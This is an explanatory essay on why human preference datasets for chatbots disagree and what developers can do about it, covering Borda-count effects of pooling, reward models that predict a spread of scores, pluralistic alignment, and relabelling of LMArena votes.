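Even if recruitment doesn't explain the difference between parents and other annotators in the invented example, the analyst still has to find out whether that difference comes from what the two groups care about.

The analyst should first check that the difference is stable. They can have both groups judge the same pairs again a few weeks later, and can also recruit new members of each group. Individual answers can change, but if a 10-point gap between the groups shrinks to 2 points in the second round, there is no lasting difference to explain.

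Both groups must also judge the same pairs under the same instructions. Community Alignment's shared prompts make this possible without new labels. With five people from each group, the gap on a single prompt has a standard error of about 30 percentage points, so the analyst has to combine many prompts that raise the same issue, such as whether to warn a user about a risk. Combining prompts about different issues could cancel out real differences, for example if parents are more cautious than other annotators about medicine but less cautious about money.

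If values explain the gap, people's stated values should predict their choices better than their group does. Before annotators see any responses, the analyst can ask them all whether a chatbot should leave risky decisions to the user, then compare parents with other annotators who gave the same answer. If the gap falls from 10 points to 2, the groups differ mainly because more parents want chatbots to intervene. If it stays at 10, either the question didn't measure the relevant value or something else causes the gap. The question should be about chatbots, because Zhang and colleagues' survey shows that general value dimensions may not apply to everyday requests.

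Annotators' written reasons can suggest what the question missed. Annotators in Community Alignment explained 44% of their choices. One preferred a response about a bike tour because its list format made the route easier to follow, which is a matter of taste. Another liked a response for treating change as an integral part of how we think about beliefs, which is closer to a value. Someone who doesn't know each writer's group should sort the reasons, so that expectations about parents don't influence the result. The reasons left in a dataset may also be unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues removed annotators who repeatedly wrote poor explanations, which may have excluded people with clear preferences but weak English.

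The remaining possibility is that the groups care about the same things but have different factual beliefs. Suppose a user asks about taking two medicines together, and one response gives a dose while the other says to ask a pharmacist first. Two annotators both value the convenience of an immediate answer at 1 and consider a bad reaction 50 times as important. The first thinks the chance of a reaction is 1 in 10, so the expected harm is 5 and they prefer the cautious response. The second thinks it is 1 in 1,000, so the expected harm is 0.05 and they prefer the dose. If both instead believed the chance was 1 in 100, but one considered a reaction 50 times as important as convenience and the other 500 times, their choices would differ because of their values.

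An experiment can separate these cases by giving a random half of each group a short, accurate note about the risk. The table shows the share of annotators who choose the cautious response in three invented results.

| Parents, no note | Others, no note | Parents, with note | Others, with note | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 69% | 67% | The others had underestimated the risk |
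| 70% | 50% | 80% | 61% | Both groups learned something, but they weigh the risk differently |
| 60% | 58% | 78% | 60% | Ignorance of the risk had hidden a difference in values |

With 400 independent labels in each cell, the standard error of the change in the gap is about 5 points, so the analyst could tell the first two results apart.

Some people may not believe the note, so the analyst should ask everyone afterwards how likely a bad reaction is, and compare parents with others who give similar estimates. If the groups' estimates still differ, part of their disagreement is about facts, or about whom to trust. The note should not recommend either response, since people may take a recommendation as an instruction.

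Annotators' backgrounds can affect both what they know and what they value. Wang and colleagues give the example of a post in D3CODE that most annotators didn't find offensive but a Japanese annotator did, because it touched on a historically sensitive topic. The other annotators may not have known the history, or they may have known it and cared less. Explaining the history to a new group of annotators would help show which is true. If most of them then found the post offensive, the original majority probably didn't know the history.

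## Choosing what to do with the two datasets

Movva and colleagues note that developers often mix several preference datasets and train one model on all of them. Pooling does not require developers to find out why the datasets differ, but it still settles every disagreement between the annotators by a voting rule that few developers choose deliberately.

### What pooling does to a disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies that rule. It starts from hidden context, meaning the influences on a label that a model can't see. In a pooled dataset, these include who the annotator was, which instruction they followed, which project they worked for, and any momentary slips. A preference model gives each response one score regardless of this context, so training has to combine the conflicting labels.

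They prove that training with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a short response first, a medium one second and a long one last. The other 40% rank the medium response first, the long one second and the short one last. The table shows how often each response beats each of the others. Adding up each response's shares gives the same order as averaging them.

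| Answer | Against short | Against medium | Against long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

The medium answer wins, even though 60% of people prefer the short one. A model fitted to these labels would give the medium answer a 58% chance of beating the short one, but the true figure is 40%. More labels of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages.

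The medium answer may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But it wins only because the long answer is included. If annotators had compared only the short and medium answers, the short one would have won by 60 to 40, so whoever chooses the responses in a dataset also influences whose preferences prevail. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If just over a third of the people who like short answers pretended to prefer the long answer to the medium one, the medium answer's total would fall below the short answer's 1.2, and the short answer would win.

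The theorem assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to come up and that the model can give any response any score. Pooling two datasets of different sizes breaks the first assumption, because the larger one contributes more comparisons. In the invented two-by-two experiment, the cautious response won 70% of the labels from A's people under A's instructions and 44% from B's people under B's. If each dataset contributes the same number of labels, the cautious response wins 57% of the pooled labels. If B contributes four times as many as A, the cautious response wins only 49%, so whether the chatbot learns to prefer it depends on which project had the budget to collect more labels.

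Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these customers make up 80% and each loses 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while each of the others gains 50. Mentioning it brings an average benefit of 9.2 but loses 80% of comparisons. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A developer who wants to take strength of feeling into account has to ask people about it, then decide how far a small group with extreme preferences should outweigh everyone else.

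### Predicting a spread of scores

A standard preference model gives little warning that people disagree, as Zhang and colleagues found with MultiPref and HelpSteer2. An alternative is to predict a range of scores for each response, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here A and B are responses, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If A's mean is 2, B's is 1, and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, A wins only 64% of the time. In the model, this can reflect divided opinions about the responses rather than similar quality.

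Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on HH-RLHF without marking which half each label came from. The share of the variation in scores that the text accounts for, r², was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two together. A different version of the model, which gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels, produced 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two types give different values on the same data, r² can be compared only within one type. In both types, it fell when the team mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

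The team also tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. For each prompt, the preference model scored a safe response and a harmful one.

| Model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
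| Single score | Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score levels, using the average | Both halves | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, using a pessimistic score | Both halves | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score is the level that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below, so a response rated well in one half of the data and badly in the other gets a low score. The improvement came from choosing to give objections extra weight; predicting a spread didn't reduce the problem by itself. The extra weight makes sense when the objection is that a response is dangerous, but in a dispute about jokes it would just favour people who dislike them.

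Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on every annotator's label and on whether each preference was slight or strong. They used AUROC to measure how well models detect pairs on which annotators strongly disagree. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks such a pair as more divisive than one annotators agree on, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
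|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Spread, trained only on which response won | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Spread, trained on all labels and their strength | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probability of each rating from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The improved spread model is as accurate as the standard one and detects some of the disagreement, but its score of 0.62 means it ranks an agreed pair ahead of a divided one 38% of the time. It is useful for choosing which pairs to send to more annotators, which is much cheaper than collecting several labels for every pair. It can't show why people disagree, because careless labels widen the spread just as conflicting values do.

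### Unfamiliar inputs, weak labels and mixed instructions

Both remedies for unfamiliar inputs worked in the census experiments by Cai and colleagues. Giving more weight to existing pairs costs almost nothing, but it requires enough pairs that resemble the unfamiliar inputs. If there are too few, the original annotators have to label new ones. Ali and colleagues paid participants about $6,000 to judge 5,475 responses on five qualities each, or about $1.10 per response. If each comparison cost the same, three labels for each of 1,000 new pairs would cost about $3,300.

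When labels are unreliable, developers are tempted to keep only the pairs on which annotators agree. Ali and colleagues tested several ways of handling disagreement in their participants' toxicity ratings, which came from about three raters per response. They trained seven language models on each version of the ratings, and GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
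|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The most common rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information and that developers should preserve it. The poor result for unanimous ratings is weak evidence for this, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of responses, leaving only about 260 of the 1,761 for training. The result for averages is more informative, because averaging also removes the disagreement, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating.

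A simpler explanation is that three ratings contain more information than one. The most common rating does little better than a single rater's, probably because three people using a five-point scale often give three different answers, and the researchers broke ties at random. Lower toxicity is also the researchers' goal, not necessarily what each rater wanted. The experiment still suggests that a developer who doesn't yet know why labels conflict should average them or keep them all, and drop labels only when repeated questions or attention checks show that the rater was careless.

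When the datasets followed different instructions, the developer can give the model the instruction as an input, or train one model per instruction and combine their scores:

combined score = w × (helpfulness score) + (1 − w) × (harmlessness score)

This makes w an explicit choice that the developer can defend or change, whereas with pooling it depends on the amounts of data. The method takes little work if someone recorded which question the annotator was answering for each label, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that such records often don't exist. The developer still has to decide which instruction the finished chatbot should follow.

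### Serving people who want different things

If the disagreement is about values, the developer should first look for a response that both sides accept. Chua and colleagues, who asked Malaysian participants which responses were acceptable, point out that picking one winner treats a runner-up that most people accept the same as a response nobody wants. Asking about acceptability takes little effort and may make a more elaborate solution unnecessary.

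If no such response exists, the developer can build a system that reflects more than one view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways to do this. Suppose a user asks whether a ten-year-old should walk to school alone.

| Kind of pluralism | What the chatbot does | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out every reasonable position in its answer | Someone must decide what is reasonable; weak positions may look as well supported as strong ones |
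| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that someone specifies, such as putting independence first | Someone must decide which perspectives to allow; broad labels encourage stereotypes |
| Distributional | Says yes as often as a chosen population would | It repeats harmful views in proportion to their popularity; someone must choose the population |

The name Overton comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that ordinary chatbots already do some of this, because long answers tend to mention several views.

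*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to summarise their answers.

Distributional pluralism suits a simulated opinion survey, but it is a strange way to give advice, since the answer a parent gets would depend on chance. Steerable pluralism suits matters such as jokes and length, where one user's choice hardly affects anyone else. None of the three kinds of pluralism helps much when the chatbot must either do something or not. For example, if a user asks for the dose of a dangerous drug and the chatbot describes both sides of the dispute over sharing it but leaves out the dose, it has refused.

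Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, also ask whether success should be defined by the judgements of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option X, a chatbot that reverses these figures still matches the overall 50% but is wrong by 60 points about each group. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a real group of people to measure it against. None of the 29 tested whether a chatbot covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

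They also warn that a chatbot can respond to a description of a group without representing the group accurately. If it becomes more cautious when a user mentions having children, it may be following a stereotype. The developer should compare its answers with those of actual parents, including on questions where parents and other people agree. For answers that list several views, Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring both coverage and validity. If people hold four views and a chatbot lists five, three of which match, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%. Without the validity measure, a chatbot could improve its score by inventing positions.

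Personalisation means adapting to one user at a time. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as steerable pluralism, while Wu and Bodhwani treat it separately, because predicting one person's choices doesn't show that a system represents the disagreement in a population. Movva and colleagues tried a narrow form on Community Alignment, adjusting only for each annotator's preference for paragraphs or lists. This improved predictions by about 1%, and they saw gains from fewer examples when they picked conversations in which the two responses differed most in format.

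The gain is small partly because most annotators already share the general preference for lists. Movva and colleagues chose formatting because personalising it carries little risk, whereas a chatbot that adapts to its users' politics could reinforce their existing views and isolate them from others. Their method lets a developer personalise some features and not others, which is harder with a model that learns all of a user's preferences at once.

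A developer may instead want to protect the people whom the model serves worst. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a project in which a language model predicts everyone's labels and the budget covers human labels for only some of them. They score each person's representation, U, as 1 minus the average squared error in that person's labels. The value of buying one more label from someone is then roughly proportional to

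(expected error removed) × (person's weight) × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The developer chooses ρ. If ρ is 1, the method maximises average accuracy. If ρ is −5, a label from someone with a U of 0.7 is worth 2.5 times as much as one from someone with a U of 0.9, other things being equal. The developer can also give a particular group more weight, but as ρ becomes more negative, protecting the worst-off person eventually overrides that extra weight.

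Ding and colleagues set ρ to −5, gave one group extra weight, and bought labels for 20% of comparisons. This recovered 75 to 86% of the average improvement they would have gotten from correct labels for every comparison. The test used synthetic profiles instead of people, so the savings with real annotators are unknown. Real annotators also answer inconsistently, and the method could spend much of its budget on someone who answers at random, since no model can predict that person's answers well.

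### Correcting errors or choosing a norm

A developer can also adopt one norm for everyone. Movva and colleagues did this with LMArena, whose voters reward answers to harmful requests that HH-RLHF's labels penalise. They trained a 3-billion-parameter preference model on LMArena's votes and tested it on the safety section of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Its accuracy was 8.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Swapping the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs that most strongly contrasted a refusal with an unsafe answer raised accuracy to 46.2%. Results on the other sections, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

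Movva and colleagues call the original votes misaligned. The best argument that overruling them corrected errors is that they were poor evidence of what a chatbot with millions of users should agree to do. LMArena asks visitors only which answer is better. Someone who requests illegal help, perhaps only to test the chatbot, may vote for the answer that complies without thinking about who could be harmed, and the potential victims have no vote. The unchanged results elsewhere also suggest that the developer lost little useful information by overruling these votes.

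The best argument that swapping the labels was a choice between norms is that the votes don't look like mistakes. Careless voters would split about evenly, but these voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response, as they also favoured sexual content. If the votes had merely been unreliable, the obvious remedy would have been to delete them. Swapping them instead created 1,000 judgements that no voter had made. The test can't show that the new labels are closer to what voters want, because the benchmark's builders had already decided which answers were correct.

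The evidence fits a choice of norm better than voter error. Researchers could test this by showing voters the same pairs again and asking which answer they want for themselves and which a public chatbot should give. If voters chose the unsafe answer for themselves and the refusal for the public chatbot, their original votes were sincere answers to a different question. Only voters who changed their minds about what they wanted for themselves would have made an error.

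A developer can still have good reasons to overrule the voters, but it should describe the change as a policy, publish the number of labels it altered and keep the original votes. The policy also affects which chatbots appear best. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with swapped labels, the ratings of 16 of 30 chatbots changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, which would raise its expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 66%. Publishing both sets of ratings would let readers see how much they depend on the policy.

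Automated tests can work against such a policy. Zhang and colleagues used their spread-predicting model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbots' answers. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. A developer whose policy is to refuse such requests needs a test that applies the same norm.

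### Where the 15 points come from

In the invented example, the model trained on dataset A scores 74% on A and 59% on dataset B, and the earlier measurements account for the whole 15-point gap.

| Source | Points | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pairs are harder than A's pairs as a whole | 3 | Give more weight to pairs in A that resemble those in B |
| B contains kinds of pairs that are rare in A | 3 | Have A's workers label such pairs |
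| B's voters are more divided | 3.5 | Ask voters again to see whether the division lasts |
| The groups received different instructions | About 4 | Choose an instruction, or give it to the model as an input |
| The groups contain different people | About 1.5 | Decide whose preferences count, or serve the groups separately |

Unfamiliar or harder inputs therefore explain 6 points, and different majorities on shared pairs explain 5.5. The last two rows divide those 5.5 points in the ratio found by the two-by-two experiment, where instructions accounted for 19 points and people for 7. That experiment measured the share of people choosing the cautious response, so the division assumes that the same ratio applies to the model's error on all shared pairs.

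That assumption could easily be wrong. The experiment used pairs that differed in caution, and an instruction to weigh harmlessness may have much less effect on how people judge jokes. If the ratio were reversed, people would account for 4 points and instructions for 1.5. The developer can check by repeating the experiment on a random sample of shared pairs. The 3,200 labels would cost about $3,500 at $1.10 each.

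The 3 points attributed to pairs that are rare in A are also provisional until A's workers label some of those pairs. The 1.5 points attributed to people may include differences in knowledge or recruitment as well as values.

Even a small average difference between voters can matter, depending on which pairs it comes from. The two majorities differ on about 16% of shared pairs, and if the same ratio applies, differences between the voters explain the disagreement on about 4% of them all. A setting for tone may be enough if those are mostly pairs about jokes, but the developer needs an explicit policy if they are about drug doses. In either case, the figures don't justify building a separate chatbot for B's voters before fixing the inputs and settling the instructions.

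### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose 60% of labels favour response X and 40% favour response Y. The developer can give everyone X, or give each person whichever response they chose last time. The table shows how often people would get the response they prefer at the time.

| Policy | Everyone wavers, choosing X 60% of the time | 60% always want X and 40% always want Y |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone X | 60% | 60% |
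| Give each person their last choice | 52% | 100% |

A developer who mistakes the firm minority for noise gives 40% of people the wrong response every time. Mistaking wavering for firm preferences lowers satisfaction by 8 points and makes the system more complicated. The losses are closer when the split is 90 to 10, at 10 points for overriding a real minority and still 8 for personalising to noise. These figures count every person and every choice equally, so they leave out any harm a response might do.

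Filtering can make a minority look much smaller than it is. If four annotators from the two firm camps label each pair and the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, the developer discards about 84% of the data. Only 16% of the remaining pairs favour Y, although 40% of people want it. A model trained on them would seem more confident and more accurate because the developer had removed most of the evidence of disagreement.

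Mistaking noise for a value does the most damage when the developer attributes that value to a group. Predictions were poor for Community Alignment's least educated annotators, possibly because they were recruited later. A developer who took those poor predictions as proof of distinct values might build a different, worse chatbot for people without higher education.
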